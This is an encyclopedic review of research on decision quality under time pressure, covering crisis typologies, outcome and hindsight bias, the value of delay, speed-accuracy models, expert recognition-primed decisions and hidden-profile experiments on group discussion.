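# Decision quality under time pressure in groups and crises

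## What a good decision is when time is short

Research on decision making under time pressure examines how individuals, groups and organizations choose when they have less time than they need, and which habits and procedures help them choose well. Psychologists use timed laboratory tasks, political scientists compare the records of international crises, and organizational researchers follow firms, fire crews and flight crews. This research matters most where mistakes are hard to undo, such as when a government answers an ultimatum or regulators have one weekend to rescue a bank.

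Rapid progress in artificial intelligence has given people another reason to care about deciding well when time is short. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the science, technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, the American project to build an atomic bomb starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles there, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the American course would have been "quite different and filled with far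 more risks."

If everything ran ten times faster, including thought, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about technology speeding up while people think, talk and learn at their old pace and institutions keep their old schedules. For example, the key advisory meeting on American approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They also imagine a century with its real length and all its inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, and expect more serious blunders in such a world. They grant that AI advisers might help a good deal, but say human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace of good decisions.

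A thought experiment cannot show that less time would have made the choices worse, and Robert Kennedy was one participant guessing about a course nobody took. Governments and AI companies have already had to make some decisions about advanced AI within days, so it matters how much harm short deadlines do, and when. To find out, researchers need a standard for a good decision that does not rely solely on the outcome.

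### Time pressure, threat and surprise

People are under time pressure when they have less time than they need, or believe they need, to make a decision in the usual way. A deadline alone does not create this pressure. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, distinguish time constraints, meaning deadlines, from the pressure people feel. They told participants how much time a task required and how much was available, asked how much pressure they would feel, and compared three models of the answers. The model that fit best used the relative difference between the two times. Under that model, a two-hour shortfall creates more pressure on a four-hour job than on a forty-hour one.

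Believing that time is short can worsen decisions even when the time available stays the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks had large wins but larger losses, and the other two, the good decks, paid less per card but left the player ahead. The instructions told everyone to pick each card within two seconds. Half the students also heard that this was typically enough time to learn the task, and half that it was typically too little. The first group drew on average 22.49 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, and the second only 9.14 more, or roughly 61 good cards in a hundred against 55. The remark about the deadline was enough to produce this gap, though scores varied widely within both groups and the stakes were play money.

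A crisis is a situation in which decision makers see a serious threat, little time and high uncertainty. The threat need not be military. *Crisis Management* (2014), an encyclopedia entry, lists both honesty in accounting and national security among the core values that a crisis can endanger. An older definition, from the political scientist Charles Hermann, has surprise instead of uncertainty, though he later dropped surprise as a necessary condition. Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, treated threat, time and surprise as the three axes of a cube. Each corner is a type of situation with its own expected style of decision.

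| Type | Threat | Time | Foreseen? | Example | Process Hermann expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | No | North Korean attack, 1950 | A few top officials decide on thin information and loose analogies |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Yes | Berlin blockade, 1948 | Officials carry out a plan they already have |
| Innovative | High | Long | No | Britain's notice that it would end aid to Greece, 1947 | Wide search, openness to new ideas |
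| Deliberative | High | Long | Yes | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 | Many agencies bargain hard |
| Circumstantial | Low | Short | No | Hostages in Stanleyville, Congo, 1964 | Other circumstances settle whether anyone acts |
| Administrative | Low | Short | Yes | Loss of a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, 1960 | Mid-level officials act if they feel confident |
| Inertia | Low | Long | No | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 | Discussion without a decision |
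| Routinized | Low | Long | Yes | Yearly question of China's seat at the United Nations | Standing procedure |

Hermann offered the last column as hypotheses. The placements are also open to argument. The U-2 flight, for example, looked like a low threat only until the Soviet government produced the pilot. Still, the cube is useful for comparing crises such as Berlin in 1948 and Korea in 1950, which both combined high threat with little time. In Berlin's case, the American commander in Germany had proposed an airlift in April, more than two months before the Soviets closed the roads in June, so much of the thinking was done before the blockade. Anyone who measures only the days between an event and the response will mistake this kind of preparation for quick thinking.

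People can also feel more or less rushed than the actual time would suggest. President Truman committed ground troops to Korea less than five days after first meeting his advisers about the attack, while Kennedy took a week to proclaim the blockade of Cuba. Hermann placed both near the short end of the scale because the officials believed they had to act before the situation changed beyond repair. Some evidence suggests that the Korean decision felt even more hurried than the number of days would suggest.

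In real crises, time pressure rarely occurs alone. Langholtz (2025), reviewing decisions under stress, lists information overload, time pressure, complexity and uncertainty as features that often occur together. If a cabinet in a crisis considers only one option, the short deadline might explain it, but so might fear, missing intelligence or the habit of consulting only a few trusted people. Stress can narrow a search even without a deadline. In an experiment with 101 undergraduates who had unlimited time, those under stress more often offered a solution before they had looked at all the alternatives, and they scanned the alternatives less systematically.

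### Good decisions that end badly

Process quality is how well people made a decision, judged by whether they compared options, sought information and heard objections. Outcome quality is how well things turned out. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation executives, puts process first and lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, fits the values of the people it serves, works in practice, and can be adjusted when new information comes in. Timing is part of whether a decision works in practice, since a choice that fits the facts can still be a disaster if it comes too late.

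*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation itself. Even if the age of 70 applies only to those who survive the surgery, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 years in pain without it, so operating is the better choice. About eight of every hundred men who choose the operation on these odds will die from it, even though their decision was as good as that of the men who survive.

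Outcomes still carry some information about the quality of a decision. Suppose the careful surgeon's patients have an 8 per cent risk of death, while a second, careless surgeon takes on patients with a 30 per cent risk for little benefit. An outsider thinks it equally likely that either surgeon performed a given operation. If the patient lives, the chance that the careful surgeon operated rises only from 50 to 57 per cent (0.92 ÷ 1.62). If the patient dies, the chance that the careless one operated rises from 50 to 79 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.38). Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a fair first sign of a bad decision to someone who knows nothing else. Using the result this way is an error when the judge already knows everything the decider knew.

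They tested for that error by giving 20 students the odds along with the result. The students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's choice to operate on the man's heart received an average rating of 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, success added 0.70 points, an effect called outcome bias. Students still gave both versions the same rating in nearly half the pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. The sample was small, but Aiyer and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

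Knowing how an event ended also makes that ending seem to have been more likely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Participants read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Falsely reporting that the Gurkas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. In all 24 comparisons, across four stories, people rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average,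 and its odds roughly doubled. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The broadest estimate, from *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), is an average effect of 0.39 across 95 studies. The bias is therefore moderate and rather dependent on the task. Short vignettes about an obscure war may also be a poor guide to how people judge a disaster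 they have lived through.

Even a moderate bias is a problem for inquiries into hurried decisions. The investigator has months to find the one message that mattered in a pile the decider had an hour to read. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote a history of the warnings before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Selection makes the problem worse. Baron and Hershey remark that governments seldom appoint commissions to study decisions that turned out well, so both lucky gambles and careful choices that worked go unexamined. A fairer inquiry would reconstruct what the deciders could have learned in the time they had and examine what they did with it.

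### The price of waiting

People tend to make more errors when they spend less time gathering evidence, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Whether more deliberation is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of delay would be, how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, and whether anyone could undo the mistake.

Suppose an official is considering a step that will gain 100 if the situation is what it seems and lose 100 if it is not. The official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is what it seems, so acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. The facts will be clear in a week. An official who waits will take the step only if it is right, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 40. Now suppose the official can act at once and reverse a mistaken step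 at the end of the week for a total loss of 10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, so waiting is better only if the loss from the delay is less than 4.

Economists call the 40 in the irreversible case quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a prospect of learning something. With no prospect of learning, the official who waits a week faces the same odds as before and has lost that time.

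Crises often complicate this because waiting can be irreversible too. Hermann measured decision time by how long the deciders had before events changed the choice they faced. In the Cuban case, officials believed that once the missiles were ready to fire, removing them would risk a launch in retaliation. If the official in the example has a 50 per cent chance of losing the option during the week, waiting is worth 30, still more than the 20 from acting now. Above a two-thirds chance of losing it, acting at once is better, even if the delay does no other harm. If the week will bring only partial answers, acting at once becomes better at a lower chance of losing the option.

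A reversible step that holds the situation in place can therefore be very useful, because it preserves the option to act later, with more information. It also helps to ask who set the deadline and what would happen if it passed, because an official who wrongly believes the option is about to vanish gives up the benefit of waiting and gains nothing in return.

### What each kind of evidence can show

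Only experiments can vary time pressure while holding everything else constant, but their volunteers usually risk nothing. *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, a study set in a virtual environment, describes how hard it is to create threat in research and to measure people's thinking under it. Records of experts at work involve real danger, but they can't show how the same expert would have handled the same fire with another hour. Coding historical crises allows comparison on a larger scale. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 81 crises and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped to shape how they decided. But the conditions that matter tend to rise and fall together in such cases, and the coders may know how each crisis ended. A study of a single case, based on tapes or an inquiry, can establish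 who raised which objection and when, though Hermann complained that detailed histories of one crisis had taught scholars little about the next. Evaluations of training can show whether people share more information or speak up sooner in an exercise, but major accidents are usually too rare to show whether the training prevents them. Simulations let researchers run one crisis many times with different players, but the players all know that nobody will die if they make a bad decision.

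## How individuals decide against a deadline: experiments and records of experts

### What stopping early costs

For simple choices, psychologists can put numbers on the speed-accuracy trade-off. They use the drift-diffusion model, which describes quick choices between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right. Each moment brings a little more evidence, some of it misleading. The decider keeps a running total that starts at zero, and answers when the total reaches either of two bounds, plus a for the right answer or minus a for the wrong one. The total drifts toward the right answer at an average rate v, while noise of strength s pushes it up and down along the way. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two formulas for the result:

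error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. With v and s both equal to 1 and a bound of 1, the decider errs 12 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the bound to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units and raises errors to 27 per cent. Doubling it to 2 cuts errors to below 2 per cent but raises the average time to 1.93 units. Each additional unit of time therefore improves accuracy by a smaller amount.

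No other method with the same error rate is faster on average, but the decider still has to choose the bound. Bogacz and colleagues show that each of several goals, such as getting the most right answers per unit of time, has a single best bound. If one unit of time passes between the end of one decision and the start of the next, a bound of 0.5 yields 0.59 right answers per unit, against 0.50 for a bound of 1. If five units pass, the bound of 1 does better, with 0.153 against 0.140. Deciding quickly therefore makes much more sense for someone with a stream of small choices than for someone who will make only a few. This measure also counts a mistake only as lost time, so anyone whose mistakes do damage should set the bound higher.

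A deadline that someone else imposes causes more errors than the decider's own choice to hurry. If an outsider stops every decision after 0.76 units of time, the error rate is 19 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when deciders choose when to stop and take the same time on average. With the fixed deadline, deciders can't save time on cases that quickly become clear and spend it on confusing ones.

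In the model, waiting does not help a decider whose evidence is bad. If v is zero, the decider does no better than chance, however long the wait. If the evidence points the wrong way on average, as it might when an opponent is planting false signals, v is negative and waiting makes errors more likely. With v at −1, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 increases the share of wrong decisions from 73 to 88 per cent.

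### Working faster, using less, switching rules

In a 1981 study of gambles, the psychologists Ben Zur and Breznitz identified three ways people cope when they have too little time to weigh all the information about their options. They can go through the same information faster, look only at the most important part, or change how they choose, which can mean anything from using a simpler rule to picking at random.

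Switching to a simpler rule can be the best response to a deadline. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) tested this by simulation in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a report that became a well-known 1988 journal article. They broke ten ways of choosing into small mental steps, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying one by another, and counted the steps. Full weighing, in which the decider multiplies each option's score on each attribute by that attribute's importance and adds up the results, took 160 steps on average. Of the other nine, one was random choice, a few were combinations of rules, and the rest were heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information.

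Payne and colleagues then stopped each rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. A rule that had a best option so far chose that option, and a rule that worked by elimination picked at random from the options not yet eliminated. The table gives the scores of four rules, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and full weighing without a time limit scores 1.

| Rule | Attributes similar in importance, 150 steps | Same, 50 steps | Some attributes much more important, 150 steps | Same, 50 steps |
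|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Add up the scores, ignoring importance | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Take the option that is best on the most important attribute | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Drop options that fall below a cutoff, one attribute at a time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Under the tightest limit, full weighing did worse than every heuristic in the table. A decider who weighs everything and runs out of time has studied some options thoroughly and never looked at others. Payne and colleagues concluded that a hurried decider should take at least a quick look at all the options before studying any of them closely. No single heuristic was best in every case. Adding up the scores did best when the attributes were of similar importance, and the elimination rule did best when some mattered much more. With 100 steps, full weighing still scored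 0.80, so the case for a heuristic depends on the limit being severe. In the simulation, every mental step also takes the same time and the decider already knows how important each attribute is, whereas a cabinet may spend most of its time arguing about that importance.

To test whether people change rules in this way, Payne and colleagues had 16 students choose among sets of four gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99. Each student would play one of the gambles for real. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, which students opened by moving the mouse onto them. The program recorded which boxes they opened, for how long and in what order. Half the choices had no time limit, and half had a limit of 15 seconds. Students in a pilot had taken about 50 seconds when unhurried.

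Under the time limit, students opened 16.7 boxes per choice instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome, 40 per cent against 37. They also shifted slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome before moving on to the next, as the heuristics that held up best in the simulation require, but this shift fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

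In the first half of the session, the time limit cut the students' average score from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. Payne and colleagues took this as a sign that people learn how to choose under a deadline. However, each set of gambles appeared twice, once with the limit and once without, so some students may have remembered gambles they had already studied without the limit.

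A second experiment, with ten students and a 25-second limit, again found faster work and slightly narrower attention, but no change of rule. Payne and colleagues ran it to explore the idea that people respond to rising pressure in a fixed order, first speeding up, then ignoring some of the information, and changing their method only when that isn't enough. With so few students, the order is still only a reasonable guess. Later work supports the broader claim that deadlines push people toward simpler rules, and Pachur (2022) cites three such studies. Simple rules can also work well when there is no deadline but delay is costly. *When time is money* reports simulations of such situations in which choosing by the most important attribute does very well, and experiments in which people mostly adapt to the cost of delay but sometimes fail to.

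Managers have options that students in a laboratory lack. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, asked 220 experienced professionals, mostly managers, to recall a recent hurried decision at work and rate how much they had used each of 37 ways of coping. The answers fell into six groups. Working longer hours and concentrating on the important information were the most common, followed by relying on intuition. Speeding up and bringing in other people tied for the next place. Questioning or ignoring the deadline came last by a wide margin, scoring 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.2 for working longer. Managers who used one method a lot tended to use the others more too.

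Maule and Summers could not tell whether the managers rarely challenged deadlines because they didn't think to or because the deadlines were real. The managers also chose which decisions to report and relied on memory to describe them. Still, the pattern is worrying because a lot can depend on who set a deadline and what would happen if it passed.

Time pressure didn't always harm the decisions in this survey. Some managers said it had given them a better process and more confidence in their choice than usual. Maule and Summers also review experiments in which a deadline made people less sensitive to trivial changes in wording, less drawn to an option merely because it was a compromise between the others, and less likely to put off choosing from a long list. But other studies they review found that deadlines make people less creative and generally lower the value of what they choose.

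### Bad news and risk

Experiments disagree about which information people neglect under time pressure. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wright found that hurried people gave more weight to negative information and neglected the positive, and Ben Zur and Breznitz later found the same. Svenson, Edland and Slovic found the opposite in 1990, with hurried people favoring positive information. Maule and Summers reconcile the results by arguing that people concentrate on whatever matters most in the task at hand, which was negative information in some experiments and positive information in others. That explanation fits both sets of results, but using it to predict what a hurried official will overlook requires knowing what the official thinks is important.

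Experiments differ on whether time pressure makes people take more risk or less. Belli, Carrillat, Zlatevska and Cowley pooled 213 effects from 83 papers published between 1981 and 2021. According to Consumer Researcher's summary, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, time pressure was associated with more risk taking in 61.5 per cent of the effects (about 131) and with less in 38.5 per cent (about 82). These shares count only the direction of each effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

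Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers create time pressure. Studies that compare a deadline with no deadline find more of a shift toward risk than studies that compare a tight deadline with a looser one. One explanation proposed in the pooled analysis is that people whose deadline tightens rely more heavily on negative information. The shift toward risk is also weaker when people read the odds than when they learn them by trial and error. The effect also depends on whether the choice involves gains or losses, in ways that vary by culture. In countries such as India, hurried people gambled to avoid losses and played safe with gains, the pattern described by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. In countries such as the United States, the pattern reversed.

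A planner therefore can't assume that a deadline will make a leader reckless, or timid.

### Commanders at the fire

Experiments usually give people unfamiliar problems, but fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, make hurried decisions about things they know well. In the 1980s a team of psychologists studied how they do this, expecting that a commander with so little time would compare just two options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it on a timeline, looking for moments when the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 such moments in 32 accounts, and in 78 per cent of them the officer had decided what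 to do in less than a minute.

In 127 of the 156 cases, officers recognized the situation as a familiar kind and knew what to do. They compared options in only 18 cases and had to invent a course of action in 11. Many denied having made a decision at all, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative that a foolish novice might have considered.

Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision, an expert's choice made by matching the situation to a known pattern and mentally testing the first workable action. It goes roughly as follows:

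1. The commander takes in the scene, including the smoke, the building, the weather and the people at risk, and recognizes it as typical of some kind of fire.
2. That recognition brings with it a goal, the signs to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response, often with a backup.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response in this particular place.
4. If it works in the imagination, the commander orders it. If there is a snag, the commander adjusts the plan, and if that fails, drops it and tries the next one.
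5. If events don't match the expectation, the commander looks at the situation again.

One rescue shows most of these steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, and two firefighters were holding her by the arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front and she was face down. He pictured his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone. A second kind of strap had the same drawback, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could buckle from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

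The belt was made for a firefighter in a heavy coat, so the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a ladder crew below. Afterwards the commander realized that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. His method had quickly given him an option that seemed workable, but in this case he missed a better one.

In another incident, a crew leader was spraying water on what looked like the center of a house fire, but the water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense," but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted because the heat, the sound and the water's effect did not fit together the way years of fighting fires had taught him to expect.

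These accounts depend on memory, and about four in ten of the incidents had happened more than a year before the interview. The researchers checked one another's coding informally but did not measure how often two coders agreed. They asked first for signs of rules and deliberate comparison, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. This useful precaution biased their questions against the conclusion they reached. A larger limitation is that they studied how the commanders decided but did not assess whether the decisions were right, and they mention errors of judgment in some of the incidents. The interviews show that experts can act quickly without comparing options, but not that they would have done worse by comparing two.

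Later studies have found that people in other professions also decide by recognition. *Decision-Making During High-Risk Events* (Reale, Salwei and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies of trained professionals making decisions under pressure, 19 of them in healthcare and the rest in the military, fire and rescue, oil installations and aviation. Every study that examined how people chose reported recognition-primed decisions. Many also reported analysis, which was more common where people had more time or had been trained to come up with several explanations. The link with training suggests that experienced people can learn to generate alternatives before settling on one. The studies varied a good deal in method and focus, and the review did not report how much better or worse one approach turned out than the other.

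### Chess players and clinicians

Researchers had studied fast recognition earlier in chess players. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters could usually identify the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best moves at all. Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a master can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces, and Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, add that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many. Knowing these patterns helps explain how a master can still play well with very little time.

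Masters can still lose something by playing fast. De Groot's grandmasters spotted a promising move quickly and then explored where it led, step by step, much as the commander on the overpass imagined turning the woman over. Under a fast clock, players can still spot promising moves mostly as well, but they have less time to check them. A player whose first idea is usually right will lose little in ordinary positions and more in the rare ones where the obvious move is a mistake.

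Research in clinical psychology gave much less reason to trust experienced judgment. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinicians, at forecasting outcomes such as success at school and violence by patients. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores, using a pool of 861 cases, and built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people judge the same evidence differently on different occasions, while a formula always gives the same result.

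Meehl's and Goldberg's judges were not especially rushed, so their results are evidence about experience more than about time. The results still bear on deadlines because people short of time fall back on what experience has taught them, and clinicians had learned less from experience than they believed.

### When to trust a quick judgment

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his showing how well it can work, were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that someone deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition should ask if the expert's environment is regular enough to be predictable, and if the expert has had enough opportunity to learn its regularities.

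Whether experts can develop reliable intuition depends partly on whether their environment is regular enough to learn from. Signs that people can observe must have stable links to what happens next, or to the results of different actions. These links can be regular without being certain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but a good player's choices reliably improve the odds. Collins, in *Expertise*, contrasts chess and poker with the stock market, where any public sign that a price will rise should already have raised it, so investors have little to learn from.

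The other is whether the expert has had the chance to learn those links, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but detailed interviews about particular cases brought out a range of signs, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults and some not yet in the medical literature. One of the researchers later helped create a program that teaches new nurses to spot the early signs.

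Confidence doesn't distinguish experts who have real skill from those who don't. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would perform in combat. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. Skilled people can also feel sure when they are wrong, since they often don't know which signs they are responding to and can't inspect them for errors.

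Experts can also fail badly in fields where they have practice. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, one of the navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahneman and Klein, this disaster led the navy to start a research program on tactical decisions under stress and helped bring together the researchers who study experts outside the laboratory.

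One-off strategic decisions, such as how to answer an ultimatum or whether to halt a new technology, mostly fail both tests. Klein's commanders had seen hundreds of house fires and could usually tell within minutes whether the water was working. A head of government may face only a few serious crises in a career, each with a different opponent and different weapons. The results can take years to appear, and nobody learns how the other options would have turned out. A leader whose gamble succeeds may take it for good judgment, just as Baron and Hershey's students judged surgeons' decisions by their outcomes. Opponents also have good reason to disguise the signs so that the evidence favors the wrong choice, which the drift-diffusion model represents as a negative v.

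Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as uncertain but still regular enough to learn, though much of what repeats in war is tactical. An officer can learn from exercises how long it takes to move a brigade and how often radios fail on the way. The question of whether a rival government will back down after a public threat comes up far less often, and exercises can't show how a real government would respond.

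Strategic decisions include smaller judgments that experts have practiced. A diplomat who has negotiated with the same minister for ten years may correctly recognize a message as a bluff, and an engineer may know at once that a repair will take weeks. A leader with little time can use these judgments without accepting the advisers' hunches about the whole crisis. It helps to ask advisers how many similar cases they have seen and how soon they found out whether they were right.

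Klein's commanders faced one situation that was new to them, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, involved several departments with no clear leader at first, and was larger than anything the local officers had handled. They compared options or invented new ones in 12 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 17 of 134 elsewhere. They had both more time and less relevant experience, so the interviews can't show which made the difference. The officers almost always worked these decisions out in discussion with others, and they eventually called in consultants.

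## How groups decide against a deadline: experiments on discussion and groupthink

The officers at the oil pumping station made their decisions by discussion, and governments and companies usually do the same when a problem exceeds one person's experience. A group knows more than any of its members, but it can use that knowledge only if they share it. Psychologists test whether members do so by giving them hidden profiles, group tasks in which the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone.

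### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose three officials must choose between plan A and plan B. All three know the same four points for B, and each also knows two points for A that the others have not heard. Each official therefore arrives preferring B, but together they know six points for A, which makes A the better plan if all the points count equally.

Chance alone makes it hard for them to find this out. If each official mentions any given fact with a probability of 40 per cent, independently of the others, a point for B, which all three know, has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, chance of coming up. A point for A, which only one of them knows, has a 40 per cent chance. On average, 3.1 of the four points for B and 2.4 of the six for A come up. Each official then knows an average of 3.6 points for A, still fewer than the four for B. If the meeting lasts long enough for everyone to mention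 70 per cent of what they know, each official ends up with an average of 4.8 points for A, more than the four for B, and the group chooses A.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, introduced the task. Groups of four students acted as a political caucus and chose among three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight strengths and the other two had four each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best one. In another 38 groups, each member read all of the best candidate's weaknesses but only two of the eight strengths, a different two for each person. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose the best candidate, even though members had been warned in the instructions that others might have different information.

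Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions people brought with them. In the groups whose information pointed toward one rival candidate, support for that rival rose from 61 per cent of members before discussion to 75 per cent after it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to search harder if their members started out split between the two weaker candidates, but those groups did no better. All seven groups that found the best candidate had at least two members who already favored him. Disagreement may therefore do little good when nobody is arguing for the best option.

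In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the same analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how many of the privately held facts members shared, but at only 0.25 with how far the group concentrated its discussion on them, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. A chair who is short of time would probably do better to get each private fact mentioned once than to dwell on a few of them.

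Hearing the facts is often not enough for a group to choose well, because people judge new information by the preference they already have. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged everything they knew. In an experiment they describe, only 7 per cent of groups found the best option when members began by stating their preferences, compared with 40 per cent when they began by going through the facts. Many meetings use the worse order and begin by asking everyone for an opinion.

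Students may have little reason to try hard, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, an experiment that paid participants and gave them all the same goals. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations. In a pretest, eight board members read all the facts and all picked the best of three candidates. With the facts divided among groups of three, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 per cent) picked that candidate, which is worse than choosing at random. Members were still fairly confident that they had chosen well, and groups that finished sooner were more confident.

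Real groups may do even worse. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the assumption that members want to cooperate. For example, a minister competing with another may deliberately withhold a useful fact.

### What hurrying does to a discussion

Steven Karau and Janice Kelly proposed the attentional focus model in 1992 to explain why time pressure helps some groups and harms others. In their account, a group with plenty of time attends to many things, including some that have little to do with the task. As time gets shorter, members drop the less important matters and concentrate on whatever stands out most. A little pressure therefore helps by reducing distraction, but too much makes people ignore things they need to consider. The effect also depends on whether the features that stand out are the ones that matter for a good decision.

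In a hidden profile, the facts everyone shares should stand out, so the model seems to imply that hurrying will hurt. Kelly and Karau's own 1999 experiment had mixed results. Groups of three worked from memory to choose between two invented cholesterol drugs. Being told to hurry led to worse choices in groups that began with a mild preference for the wrong drug. It seemed to help slightly in groups that began with a strong preference for the wrong drug, though the difference was not statistically significant.

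In *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, Bowman (2002) suspected that the 1999 instructions had also made the hurried groups feel more accountable. Bowman reran the drug task with 118 groups, all set up to strongly prefer the wrong drug. Hurried groups had a stopwatch on the table and could win a cash prize in a lottery open only to the fastest correct groups. The others could win the same prize for a correct choice at any speed. Some groups worked from memory, some kept their fact sheets, and some had fact sheets with each member's unique facts underlined.

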